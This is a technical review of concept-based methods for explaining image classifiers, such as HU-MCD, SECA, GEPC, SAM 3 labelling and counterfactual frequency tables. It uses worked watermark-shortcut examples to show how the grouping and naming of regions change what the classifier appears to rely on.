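The final layer of the classifier is linear. With weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ called the bias, the class score for a feature vector $\phi$ is $w\cdot\phi+b$. MCD and HU-MCD split $\phi$ into one part $\phi^l$ for each concept and a remainder $\phi^\perp$ at right angles to all the concepts. The class score then splits in the same way:

$$w\cdot\phi=\sum_l w\cdot\phi^l+w\cdot\phi^\perp$$

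Suppose a network has only three features. One concept, "head", consists of multiples of (1, 0, 0), and another, "watermark", of multiples of (1, 1, 0). A horse photograph has the feature vector (5, 2, 4), the weights for "horse" are (1, 0.2, 0.3), and the bias is −0.6. The only way to split the vector is:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Head | (3, 0, 0) | 3.0 |
| Watermark | (2, 2, 0) | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
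| Remainder | (0, 0, 4) | 1.2 |
| Total | (5, 2, 4) | 6.6 |

Adding the bias gives the class score, 6.0. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the class score without the bias, a property called completeness. HU-MCD therefore computes the contributions with one pass through the classifier for each region and some linear algebra, without sampling or a surrogate. However, it can score concepts exactly only in a layer followed only by linear steps.

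A complete explanation can still use the wrong concepts. Suppose the clustering had represented the watermark by (0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). The head would then contribute 5.0 and the watermark only 0.4, while the remainder would still be 1.2 and the total 6.6. A reviewer would see an equally complete explanation in which the watermark hardly matters.

The remainder is more informative because it contains evidence not covered by any concept. If HU-MCD drops a small tag in step 1, the remainder includes the tag's effect on the whole image's score, at least to the extent that the tag's features differ from those of the concepts. A large remainder indicates that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

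Vielhaben and colleagues also define a completeness score for the class as a whole. They split the weight vector in the same way as the feature vector and calculate

$$\eta=1-\frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

In the example, $w^\perp$ is (0, 0, 0.3), so $\eta=1-0.09/1.13\approx0.92$. The concepts cover 92% of the squared length of the weight vector, but the remaining 8% supplies 18% of this photograph's total of 6.6. These shares differ because $\eta$ doesn't depend on how strongly a feature is active in any image.

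Adding directions can also produce a high $\eta$, since concepts that span all the features would leave no remainder. The clusters in the previous table cover 50% of the weight vector with about 212 of the 2,048 directions, while a random choice of that many would cover about 10% on average. But $\eta$ also varies between classifiers. With five concepts for "beach wagon", it was 0.89 for the original ResNet-50 weights and 0.49 for weights from a newer training procedure. A low value may therefore reflect a classifier with more varied features rather than bad clusters.

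HU-MCD also computes its class-level concept scores by splitting the weight vector, so they aren't averages of local explanations. They measure the classifier's sensitivity to a concept but not how often the concept occurs. Once a cluster of watermarks exists, its score would be the same whether the watermark appears in a fifth of the horse images or in all of them. Averaging the contributions $w\cdot\phi^l$ over the images of a class would account for frequency.

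The scores of separate regions also don't have to add up to the score of their image. HU-MCD calculates a feature vector for each region with the rest of the image hidden, and the split fully accounts only for the score from that vector. If two regions are each enough for a high "horse" score, the sum of their scores would be far above the score of the whole photograph.

### Tests of HU-MCD

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ten ImageNet classes, including "zebra", "police van" and "golden retriever". They first tested whether people can recognise the concepts. Each of 41 participants saw 15 test images, five from each method, with one region highlighted. For each image, they chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to, with each concept illustrated by ten example regions. Participants also marked which concepts they recognised and described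 those in one or two words.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable concepts with a unique description | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

MCD's rate of correct matches is not far above the 20% expected from guessing, even though participants recognised half of its concepts. People described MCD's different concepts in nearly the same words, which explains the low rate. For example, its concepts for a dog might all look like "dog".

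The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, which probably raised all three accuracies. This exclusion is unlikely to explain the gap between the methods, because every participant judged all of them. A more important limitation is that participants saw only the ten regions that fitted each concept best as examples. Clustering errors are more likely among regions that fit less well. Segment Anything's clean outlines may also be easier to compare than MCD's blurred blocks, regardless of how well the regions are grouped.

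Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether the concepts matter to the classifier by removing (deletion) or revealing (insertion) whole concepts in 500 new images, from the highest contribution to the lowest. They plotted the classifier's accuracy against the share of hidden pixels. In the deletion test, HU-MCD's curve fell faster than those of ACE and MCD. In the insertion test, ACE did little better than a random order, while HU-MCD was better than MCD at first and at least comparable later. The results are curves without summary numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

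ACE was at a disadvantage in these tests because it gives a concept the same score in every image, while the other two methods could adapt the order to each image. The tests also included only concepts present in at least 75% of the images. This makes the averages more stable, but it excludes anything as rare as the PASCAL VOC tag.

HU-MCD found at least one suspicious concept without any labels. Its concepts for "tailed frog" included a cluster of human hands, presumably because people were holding the frogs. Grobrügge and colleagues did not test whether HU-MCD would detect a shortcut they had planted, so there is no estimate of how many shortcuts it misses.

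### Grouping errors

In the four horse photographs, one watermark is at the bottom left and scores 0.30. The other is at the top right, next to the sky, and scores 0.35. Suppose the network's features for the second watermark resemble those of the sky, for instance because both are pale and smooth. The table compares the average scores under the correct grouping with those under three possible errors.

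| Grouping | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Correct | heads 0.425, watermarks 0.325, grass 0.233, sky 0.05 |
| One watermark joins the sky | heads 0.425, single watermark 0.30, grass 0.233, watermark and sky 0.20 |
| Both watermarks join the sky | heads 0.425, watermarks and sky 0.233, grass 0.233 |
| Both watermarks join the heads | heads and watermarks 0.392, grass 0.233, sky 0.05 |

In the second row, the shortcut is split between two clusters. One contains a single region, and a filter like ACE's would remove it as too rare. The other ranks last, with an average score of 0.20. A reviewer who saw only that average would have no reason to suspect that it combines 0.35 for a watermark with 0.05 for some sky. The region scores are the same as in the first row, so better scoring would not prevent this error. Checking the spread of scores within each cluster would help, since the watermark and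 sky scores differ by 0.30.

Ghorbani and colleagues report both kinds of error in ACE's output. Some clusters had no recognisable theme, although none of these were among the five most important concepts in the 100 classes they examined. ACE also divided the ocean into three concepts (wavy, calm and shiny water), all of similarly high importance. Splitting a concept may leave the averages roughly right, but it makes each part look rarer than the whole. A split is not an error if the network itself treats the parts differently, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether it does so for the three kinds of water.

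The number of clusters affects which error is more likely, and there is no agreed way to choose it. ACE uses 25 and CONE-SHAP uses 20. MCD adds concepts until $\eta$ reaches a target such as 0.5. HU-MCD uses the average number of regions per image, which adapts to the class but works best if most images contain the same kinds of thing. The four photographs have ten regions of four kinds, or an average of 2.5 regions per image. With two or three clusters, at least two kinds have to share one, as in the third row. Kinds that occur in only a few images, which often include shortcuts, push the true number of kinds above the average.

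The last row shows a possible consequence of measuring similarity with the classifier's own features. HU-MCD compares features from the last hidden layer, just before the decision. If the classifier has learned to treat a watermark as evidence for a horse, the watermark and the horse's head may have similar features in that layer. The clustering would then correctly reflect how the classifier works, but someone who looked at the most typical members would see heads and conclude that the classifier relies on them.

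Earlier layers are less affected by the class decision. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, they are also better for comparing textures and colours, whereas later layers are better for objects. HU-MCD can't use earlier layers for its exact split, which may partly explain a criticism from a paper presenting a rival method. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft.

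Another option is to measure similarity with a network other than the classifier being explained. *CBM-Bench* (2026) describes D-CBM, which takes regions from SAM 2, computes their features with the image-and-text model CLIP, and groups them with k-means. A separate network like CLIP is unlikely to group a watermark with a horse's head, but it might merge regions that the classifier treats differently, such as watermarks in the one typeface the classifier has learned and watermarks in other typefaces. This is not a problem for D-CBM, because it uses the groups as concepts for building a new classifier rather than for explaining an existing one.

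### Newer ways of finding concepts

Much recent research replaces clustering with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each feature vector as a combination of a few of them. A region can then belong to several concepts, such as "striped" and "leg", instead of a single cluster.

Clustering rebuilds features more accurately than sparse autoencoders, a newer technique, in most of the ResNet-50 layers reported by Kim, Han and Kwak (2026). *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* measured the error after rebuilding each feature vector from the concepts, relative to the length of the vector. Bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a cluster in two, had the lowest error in six of the eight layers. In those six, the sparse autoencoder's error was between 1.25 and 1.90, which is worse than replacing every vector with zeros. The autoencoder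 was slightly better in the two layers closest to the output, the part of the network from which HU-MCD takes its features, with an error of 0.48 against 0.51 in the last layer.

The comparison allowed eight concepts per feature, or over 16,000 in the last layers, with 50,000 vectors to learn from. With about three vectors per concept, a low error does not show that the concepts are broad enough to summarise a class. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a related kind of dictionary on vision transformers. They found that larger dictionaries captured more of the network's activity, but their entries were less likely to have a single meaning, so they settled on 6,144 entries as a compromise. Their result suggests that the number of concepts should not be chosen by completeness or reconstruction error alone.

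Kim and colleagues also identify a problem with matching concepts to places in vision transformers, which mix information from the whole image at an early stage. A feature can be active at one position because of something elsewhere. One feature in their study responds to groups of three, such as two dogs and a person, but the positions where it is most active seem arbitrary. MCD's maps could be misleading for such networks. HU-MCD avoids the problem by passing only one region at a time through the network, so the input contains nothing else to mix in.

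Sparse autoencoders also produce split and mixed concepts. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) gives examples from a widely used version, in which two concepts for one image have nearly the same reference pictures and another concept covers both wheat and bread. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also change the concepts. An earlier variant appeared stable across runs, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to the runs sharing a starting point. K-means also depends on its random start, so repeating the clustering from several starts is a sensible check on any aggregated explanation that uses it. A watermark cluster that appears in only one of five runs deserves less confidence than one that appears in all five.

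Fidelity tests may not show which grouping is best. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), a study of language models, compared clustering methods by removing each concept's direction from the features and measuring the change in the model's confidence. For RoBERTa, the changes were about 0.47 to 0.73, and a new method and k-means differed by less than 0.02 on each of three datasets. The gap was larger for some other models, with 0.12 against 0.05 in one case. If image classifiers behave similarly, two groupings could often score equally well on such a test even though only one keeps the watermarks together.

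## Giving regions names and what the names add

Clustering sorts regions into numbered groups, and someone then has to work out what each group shows. With semantic labels, each region first gets a word, and regions with the same word form a group. The words can come from people viewing the images, from a few annotated images whose labels a program copies to the rest, or from a segmentation model that takes text as input.

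### Names from people

In 2021, segmentation models with a fixed list of labels were too coarse for explaining many classifiers. One of them outlined a whole ambulance as a single region and labelled it "bus", although a classifier might rely on the stripes or the flashing lights. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, therefore asked people for the names. Their method, SECA, has five steps:

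1. A saliency method marks the most influential pixels in a random sample of the images.
2. Crowd workers draw a box around each thing they recognise in the marked areas. They name its type in one word and add attributes such as colour or texture, for example "cross" and "blue".
3. A program corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings. It compares the words by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect how people use each word.
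4. The program builds a table with one row per image and one column per word. An entry is 1 if the word describes something in the image's marked areas, and 0 otherwise.
5. Statistical tests measure how closely each column goes with the classifier's predictions.

The table gives images the shared columns that tabular data already have. Users can also combine columns, for example to ask about images with a stripe but no flashing light.

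SECA measures association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For a yes-or-no column and $n$ images, it is

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the observed counts are from the counts one would expect if the word had nothing to do with the prediction. Suppose a classifier labels 150 images "ambulance" and 150 "van", and workers find a cross in 60 of the ambulance images and none of the van images. Then $\chi^2=75$ and $V=0.5$. The region scores play no part in this. A cross counts the same whether it was the most influential thing in its image or only just influential enough for the workers to see it marked.

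To test SECA, Balayn and colleagues printed text onto photographs of pedestrians and trained classifiers to predict gender. In one version, the text showed the time of day for one gender and only the date for the other. "Hour" and "minute" ranked highest, with a V of 0.93. SECA also recovered three other planted patterns, involving the colour of the text, city names, and combinations of colour and time. However, the researchers named the regions themselves in these tests, knowing what they had planted. Some irrelevant words also appeared in the results. "Coat" reached 0.19 in one test because coats were next to the printed text, and the published lists stop at 0.2.

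A cutoff of 0.2 on V could remove a rare shortcut. If two classes are the same size and a tag appears in only one of them, V is 0.33 when the tag is on 20% of that class's images but only 0.16 when it is on 5%, even if the classifier relies on the tag whenever it appears.

Balayn and colleagues then compared crowd workers' annotations with their own on photographs of lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish. The workers' annotations revealed the main background shortcuts, including water for sharks, grass and trees for tench, and plates for lobsters. But at the finest level of detail, only 48% of the crowd's concepts matched one of the researchers', and the crowd found 61% of the researchers' concepts. Balayn and colleagues attributed most of the mismatch to vocabulary. For example, workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". Some workers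 were more precise than the researchers and distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its tail fin. The automatic grouping of words also made mistakes, such as putting a lobster's antenna with network equipment.

Naming regions by hand is slow. Three workers each spent an average of 28 minutes on a batch of ten images, or 8.4 minutes of work per image. Balayn and colleagues needed about 300 images, or 42 hours of work, to recover nearly every concept with a V above 0.2, and their tasks had only two or three classes. At 100 images per class, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 14,000 hours. Much of the work would also have to be redone for a new classifier, because workers name only what a classifier's saliency maps highlight.

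### Names copied from annotated images

Rathore and Tadepalli reduce this work by letting a program copy names from a small set of annotated images. For their system, GEPC (Global Explanations via Part Correspondence), people outlined and named the parts in 15% of the images in a bird dataset and a car dataset. For ImageNet, GEPC uses PartImageNet, which already has part labels for about 24,000 images in 158 categories.

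GEPC divides each unlabelled image into SLIC superpixels and finds the most similar annotated image. For each superpixel, it then finds the point in the annotated image that best matches the superpixel's centre and copies the name of the part at that point.

The matching technique, hyperpixel flow, describes each point by features from several layers of a neural network, since early layers respond to colours and textures and later ones to parts of objects. For two points with feature vectors $f$ and $f'$, the appearance score is

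$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{f\cdot f'}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert f'\rVert}\right)^{d}$$

where a higher exponent $d$ suppresses weak matches. Each possible match also implies a shift from one image to the other, and matches that agree on a shift support each other. For instance, a patch of brown feathers may look like both the wing and the chest in the annotated image. If the head and the tail both match points 30 pixels further right, the patch will probably match whichever of the two is also about 30 pixels further right.

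On average across the 158 categories, 84.3% of the copied names were correct. The rate was 95.0% for sports cars and 84.1% for walker hounds. An explanation that mentions several parts is more likely to contain a wrong name. If each name has an 84.3% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three names in a three-part explanation are right about 60% of the time.

GEPC's local explanations are minimal sufficient sets of superpixels rather than region scores. A set is sufficient if the classifier's score for the class stays above 90% of its original value when everything outside the set is blurred. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. In the earlier photograph of a horse's head, a watermark and some grass, the output for the full image is 0.95, so the threshold is 0.855. The head and the watermark together reach 0.90. Every other pair and every single region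 falls below the threshold, so the head and watermark are the photograph's only minimal sufficient set. Other images can have several such sets. GEPC looks for them with a beam search, which extends only the most promising sets at each step instead of trying every combination.

Replacing the superpixels with their names turns each set into a rule, such as "head, wing and beak are enough". GEPC then summarises the class with a greedy set cover algorithm. It picks the rule that holds for the most images, sets those images aside, and repeats this with the rest until every image has a rule. Suppose "head and beak" is enough in six of ten images, "head and wing" in five, and "tail" in two. The algorithm picks "head and beak" first. If three of the five images for "head and wing" are among those six, that rule adds only two images, and "tail" covers the last two.

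This keeps the list short, but it can hide a shortcut. Suppose that in three images the classifier can recognise the class from the head and beak, but also from a watermark alone, with no bird visible. The rule "head and beak" already covers these images, so the watermark is never added to the list.

Rathore and Tadepalli derived the rules from 70% of each class's images and checked how many of the other 30% the rules covered. They also ran a five-fold cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the images once. They plot the coverage for a few classes but give no overall figure. For birds and cars, but not for ImageNet, rules about position, such as "head above body", covered more held-out images than lists of parts did. Such rules are less specific, since many different sets of parts include a head above a body.

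High coverage would mean that the rules apply to new images, but the names could still be wrong. GEPC's vocabulary is also limited to "background" and the parts that people annotated. A watermark can at best be labeled "background", which Rathore and Tadepalli left out of the rules about position because they considered it uninformative.

### Names from text prompts

Open-vocabulary segmentation takes a phrase and returns the regions that fit it, with the phrase as their name. Grounded SAM does this with two models. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever fits the phrase, and Segment Anything turns the boxes into masks (Wu, Liu and Zhen, *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, 2026). DINO-X is a single model that can work with or without a prompt. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic regions of each class they studied, removed any that were too abstract to detect, and gave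 DINO-X the rest as prompts.

Meta's SAM 3, from November 2025, takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a separate mask for every object that matches it. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (*SAM 3*, 2025) trained it on 52 million carefully checked masks with 4 million different phrases, and on a larger set labelled by other models. They also included phrases for things that an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly detected in the picture. In a smaller training run, 30 such phrases per image raised the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the correct ones from 0.44 to 0.68.

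On the developers' own benchmark, SAM 3 scores 54.1 out of 100, compared with 21.3 for DINO-X and 72.8 for people. The score is the accuracy of the masks multiplied by the accuracy of judging whether the thing is in the image. SAM 3 takes about 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre chip, so it could search 1,000 images for twelve words in about six minutes.

SAM 3 estimates separately whether something is in the image and where it is. A presence score $p$ gives the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image, and each candidate object $i$ has a match score $d_i$. The final score is

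$$s_i=d_i\,p$$

and SAM 3 keeps the candidates with $s_i\ge 0.5$. If a candidate for "watermark" has a match score of 0.9 but the presence score is 0.4, the final score is 0.36 and SAM 3 drops it. A presence score below 0.5 removes every candidate in the image at once.

### Examples instead of words

Users can also prompt SAM 3 with an example. A box around one dog returns all the dogs in the picture, and negative boxes mark things to leave out. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2026) point out in *Toward Robust In-Context Segmentation via Concept Guidance* that an example applies only to the image that contains it, so SAM 3 does not directly support matching regions across a dataset this way. If it did, a user could draw a box around one watermark and find the others in the dataset without using any words.

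*Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Meets SAM3* (2026) gets around the restriction by putting both images on one canvas, which SAM 3 processes as a single picture. Chen and colleagues use this technique successfully, but together with a phrase. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that it brought no improvement over a simpler method. In a test on six projects in *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026), going from five examples to twenty worsened results on five projects and improved none by more than 0.001. Tsai, Lin and Wang (2026), in *CASE*, found that SAM 3 does not consistently leave out what negative examples show, so a user can't rely on it to find one kind of printed text and exclude another.

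### How wording affects what SAM 3 finds

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that the presence score can reject things that SAM 3 has located. SAM 3 also outputs a score for every pixel, and they read this pixel map before applying the presence score. The table shows how often SAM 3 accepted each phrase and how well the pixel map overlapped with the correct region.

| Images | Phrase | Accepted | Overlap (IoU) |
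|---|---|---|---|
| Glass objects | "glass" | 93% | 0.878 |
| Glass objects | "see-through object" | 1% | 0.840 |
| Camouflaged animals | the animal's name | 67% | 0.797 |
| Camouflaged animals | "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.767 |

SAM 3 located the glass almost equally well with both phrases but rejected "see-through object" on 99% of the images. In all 18 pairs that Wu and colleagues tested, SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often than the descriptive phrase. Setting the presence score to 1 recovers many of the lost regions, but SAM 3 can then no longer reject a phrase when the object is absent, so it might find watermarks in images that have none.

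Describing how a region looks can work better than using a noun for what it is. *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* cites a test by SAM 3's developers in which the model scored 0.085 with "nucleus" and 0.509 with "bright spots" on microscope images of cells. Anyone who uses SAM 3 to name regions should therefore try several wordings. If the model finds no match for a phrase in any image, there are no regions to average for that phrase, and a reader may conclude that the images don't contain the feature.

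### Whether aggregation needs names

ACE, CONE-SHAP and HU-MCD all summarise a class with numbered clusters, although Hinns and Martens write that aggregating explanations of images "implies the need for some semantic concepts", which they provide by labelling the regions. In the four horse photographs, the average scores are the same whether we call the groups "head", "watermark", "grass" and "sky" or A, B, C and D.

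Averaging therefore requires matching regions across images, and naming them is only one way to do that. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Hinns and Martens's later statement that EAC does not "inherently" support aggregation is easier to defend, because EAC's output does need a further step before anyone can combine it, though that step can be either clustering or naming.

Any correspondence between regions, named or not, lets a user average the scores in a group, see how much they vary, count the images in which the group occurs, and hide its regions to measure the effect. Naming the group mainly helps human readers. They understand a row labelled "watermark" immediately, but for "cluster 7" they have to look at sample regions and may still not recognise them, as happened with many concepts in the HU-MCD study.

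Words also make it easier to compare classifiers and datasets. The clusters in one classifier's features may have no counterpart in another's. Rathore and Tadepalli could compare the rules for ResNet-50, DenseNet and VGG19 on the same species of albatross because all three sets of rules used the same part names. Clusters from a separate network such as CLIP would also allow this comparison, since they would be the same for every classifier, but another research group would need that network and the cluster centres to use them. Anyone can look for a named feature, such as a watermark, without either.

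A named finding is also easier to test. One can test any cluster that seems important by hiding its regions and checking how the classifier's output changes. If the cluster is known to show watermarks, one can also paste a watermark onto a picture of a car, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, or collect horse photographs from a source that doesn't add them. Names also let people state a hypothesis before seeing any results. Balayn and colleagues give the example of an auditor who asks whether a classifier recognises ambulances by the cross and flashing lights or by the blue sky.

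### What words cost

The vocabulary may lack the word that matters. COCO's 133 labels do not include "watermark", as Hinns and Martens note, so a model trained on those labels cannot label a watermark, the standard example of a shortcut. Open-vocabulary models have no fixed list of labels, but the one Hinns and Martens used returned wrong regions more often than models with fixed labels did. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised terms, such as aircraft types and medical vocabulary, especially in unusual kinds of image such as thermal pictures. Everyday words can also be ambiguous. "Mirror" may or may not include the frame, which changes the region and therefore its score.

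Wrong labels distort the averages. If a share $e$ of the regions named "watermark" show something else, the average score for the word is

$$(1-e)\,a+e\,b$$

where $a$ is the average score of the real watermarks and $b$ that of the wrongly named regions. In the four photographs, $a$ is 0.325 and the sky scores 0.05. If 30% of the "watermarks" in a larger set with the same averages were really sky, the score for "watermark" would fall to 0.24. Missing some watermarks does less damage to the average, provided the model misses them at random, although watermarks will then look rarer than they are. If it mostly misses faint watermarks, and the classifier relies less on those, the average will be too high.

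The choice of words can change the conclusion even if every label is correct. In the fish task of Balayn and colleagues, separate words for the parts of a shark had V values of about 0.65 or lower, while the background reached 0.74. Merging the parts into "shark" raised the value to 0.83. The classifier therefore appears to rely mainly on the background when the parts are listed separately, but mainly on the shark when they are merged.

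A list of words also limits what anyone can discover. For aeroplanes, most people would list wings, engines, sky and runway, but probably not the blue border that software adds to a photograph. HU-MCD found the human hands in pictures of tailed frogs without a list, and hands would probably not be on a list of a frog's characteristic parts. SECA is less limited because its workers describe whatever the saliency maps highlight. But they still have to recognise it as something, and a plain border may not seem worth naming.

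One partial remedy is to treat the unnamed pixels of each image as a separate region. Hinns and Martens do this in one experiment and label the region "unrecognised". If that region is often important, the list of names is missing something, although someone still has to look at the images to find out what.

### Naming clusters after finding them

Clustering regions before naming them does not require a predefined list of names. A person or a vision-language model looks at typical regions from each cluster and suggests a name. The scores don't depend on the names, so anyone can correct a bad name without recomputing the scores.

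Naming a cluster works only if the cluster shows one kind of thing. Balayn and colleagues tried to name ACE's clusters to compare them with SECA's concepts, and they accepted a name if it fitted at least five of ten sample regions. They found most clusters hard to name. One cluster mixed grey water with a shark's grey fin and belly, so it could represent either the colour or the animal's body. Even when a cluster is recognisable, people may choose different words for it, as they did in ACE's own study. A name can also hide a mistake, such as watermarks in a cluster called "head".

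A technique from Chen and colleagues could help check such names. Their system gets one image with a marked region and has to find the same kind of thing in a second image. A vision-language model proposes several phrases for the marked region, and SAM 3 tries each phrase on both images. The score of a phrase is

$$S=\mathrm{IoU}\times p$$

where the IoU compares the marked region with what SAM 3 finds in the first image, and $p$ is the presence score in the second. The vision-language model then refines the promising phrases, and SAM 3 tests them again. On a benchmark with 920 categories, the system scored 55.4 with one marked image, compared with 35.2 for the best earlier method that needed no training. Part of this improvement may come from SAM 3 itself or from the combined canvas, which the system uses alongside the phrase.

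SAM 3 could test a cluster's proposed name by searching all the images for it. One would then count the regions it finds inside and outside the cluster. If a search for "watermark" finds 36 of a cluster's 40 regions and little else, the name fits. If it also finds 60 watermarks in other clusters, the clustering has probably split them up. If it finds almost none of the cluster's regions, the name may be wrong, or SAM 3 may have rejected a correct phrase because of a low presence score, so other wordings are worth trying. A cluster that no phrase fits can keep its number and sample images, and its average score remains usable.

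## Combining scores by region name

Once regions have names, a program can combine their scores much like the columns of a table. Researchers still have to choose what to record for each region and what to divide the totals by. Depending on those choices, the same watermark can rank near the top or bottom.

### The saliency of one named region

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, combined scores for a single name. They wanted to know whether a network that diagnoses skin lesions relies on the ink with which doctors mark the place for a biopsy. They trained a small segmentation network to outline the ink, computed a saliency map for each photograph, and averaged the map over the ink. For a saliency map $A$ and a set $M$ of $|M|$ ink pixels, the mean saliency is

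$$m=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M}A_{x,y}$$

The global saliency is the average of $m$ over many photographs.

This number is hard to interpret on its own. Hinns and Martens note that a global saliency of 15 could be high or low, depending on the saliency method, the images and the classifier. Multiplying every map by ten would raise the 15 to 150 without changing what the classifier relies on. The problem is smaller if the pixel scores of each image add up to the classifier's confidence. With a confidence of 0.9 and 224×224 pixels, the average pixel scores 0.000018, so a mean of 0.00005 on the ink would make ink pixels nearly three times as influential as the average pixel. Even then, scores from different classifiers may not be comparable. Pfau and colleagues found two networks with similar confidence levels but different distributions of saliency, and concluded that they had to rescale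 each network's values separately.

They therefore used the measure for comparisons. In the original training data, 48% to 76% of the images had ink, depending on the diagnosis. In a second training set, 66% of the images for every diagnosis had ink. With this second set, saliency on the ink varied less between diagnoses (a variance of 0.003 instead of 0.007), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

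The mean also doesn't show whether the ink counts for or against a diagnosis. The first network had high saliency on ink for melanoma, although ink was less common in melanoma images than in images of four of the six other diagnoses. Pfau and colleagues suspect that the network confuses ink with dark pigment. Using a larger version of the data, they measured accuracy as they included images with more and more saliency on the ink. Accuracy rose for melanoma and for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, and fell for the other diagnoses. One would expect this if the network treated ink as evidence for those two.

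### Counterfactual frequency tables

Global saliency requires someone to choose the region in advance. Counterfactual frequency tables, which Hinns and Martens introduced in 2024, cover every named region. They record whether editing a region changes the predicted class, and don't use saliency maps. The method builds on *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020), which searches one image for a set of regions whose removal changes the predicted class, with all of them needed for the change. In one of its examples, removing such a set changed the prediction from "warplane" to "wing".

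To make a table, Hinns and Martens edit one region at a time:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into named regions.
2. A program edits one region, for example by blurring it or painting over it.
3. The classifier classifies the edited image. If the class differs from the original one, the program records the region's name.
4. After repeating this for every region and image, the program counts the class changes for each name.

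Write $f(x_i)$ for the predicted class of image $i$ and $e_{ij}$ for the image after editing its region $j$. The count for the name $l$ is

$$\mathrm{CoF}(l)=\sum_i\sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\text{region } j \text{ has name } l \text{ and } f(e_{ij})\neq f(x_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The type of edit determines what the table can show. In a first test, Hinns and Martens trained a network on handwritten digits, giving each digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour. Changing the background to the next digit's colour changed the prediction every time. A saliency map would probably have highlighted the background too, but it could not have shown that the prediction depended on its colour.

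A class change is observed directly in the classifier's output, so there is no doubt about its fidelity to the edited image. However, counting only class changes discards most of the evidence. In the earlier photograph of a head, a watermark and some grass, the output for "horse" was 0.95. Hiding the grass lowers it to 0.90, hiding the watermark to 0.75, and hiding the head to 0.65. If the classifier assigns the class "horse" whenever this output is above 0.5, no single edit changes the class, and the photograph adds nothing to the table. The counts therefore come mostly from images that were already close to being classified differently.

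### The climbing photographs

For a more realistic test, Hinns and Martens used Biased Action Recognition, a dataset of six activities. Every climber in its training images is on a natural rock wall, while the test images show indoor walls. A network trained on this dataset classified 99.4% of the training images correctly but only 21.4% of the test images. Hinns and Martens then blurred the regions of the training images one at a time. For climbing, blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of the class changes, followed by trees (11.7%), dirt (6.7%) and mountains (6.3%).

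This points to the right shortcut without using the test set. But 46.2% is a share of all class changes, so it doesn't show how often blurring rock changed the class. Rock probably fills much of a typical climbing photograph, and blurring that much of a picture could cause errors even in a classifier that had learned to recognise climbers.

Blurring may have hidden other shortcuts. Hinns and Martens observe that blurring snow or still water may have little effect, while blurring fur can change a picture considerably. In one of the other five classes, the most frequent name was a kind of water, yet the top three names together accounted for only four class changes, even though every class had at least 163 training images. Either that classifier relied on no single region, or blurred water still looked enough like water.

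### What the denominator does

Hinns and Martens also trained a network to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse training images, which is about 5% of all the training images. They then calculated the percentages in two ways:

| Name | Class changes, as a share of all images | Class changes, as a share of images where the model found the region |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
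| Grass | 4.6% | below 15% |
| Horse | 2.9% | below 15% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |

The watermark is last among the seven names that Hinns and Martens list for the first measure, but it is first for the second. The two figures are consistent. If each image has at most one watermark, then

$$\text{share of all images}=\text{share where found}\times\text{frequency of the region}$$

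so the model found a watermark in $1.2/24.5=4.9\%$ of the images. This fits the 5% that had one. The same calculation gives about 33% for trees. Trees cause more class changes in total because they are nearly seven times as common.

Neither column identifies the shortcut by itself. In the last column, banners come within a point of the watermark, although nobody planted them. Dividing by the number of occurrences also makes the figures for rare names unreliable. Hinns and Martens left out names that occurred in fewer than 20 images, but even with 20 images, a count of five class changes is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 50%.

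The rows are also not fully comparable, because the edits differed. Hinns and Martens blurred every region except watermarks. Blurring might leave a watermark readable, so they used a generative model to fill that area with new content (inpainting). Some of the watermark's lead over rock or sand may therefore come from the stronger edit. Some names are also unreliable. The segmentation model often labelled zebras as horses, so the row "horse" combines both animals, and a reader can't tell which one the classifier depends on.

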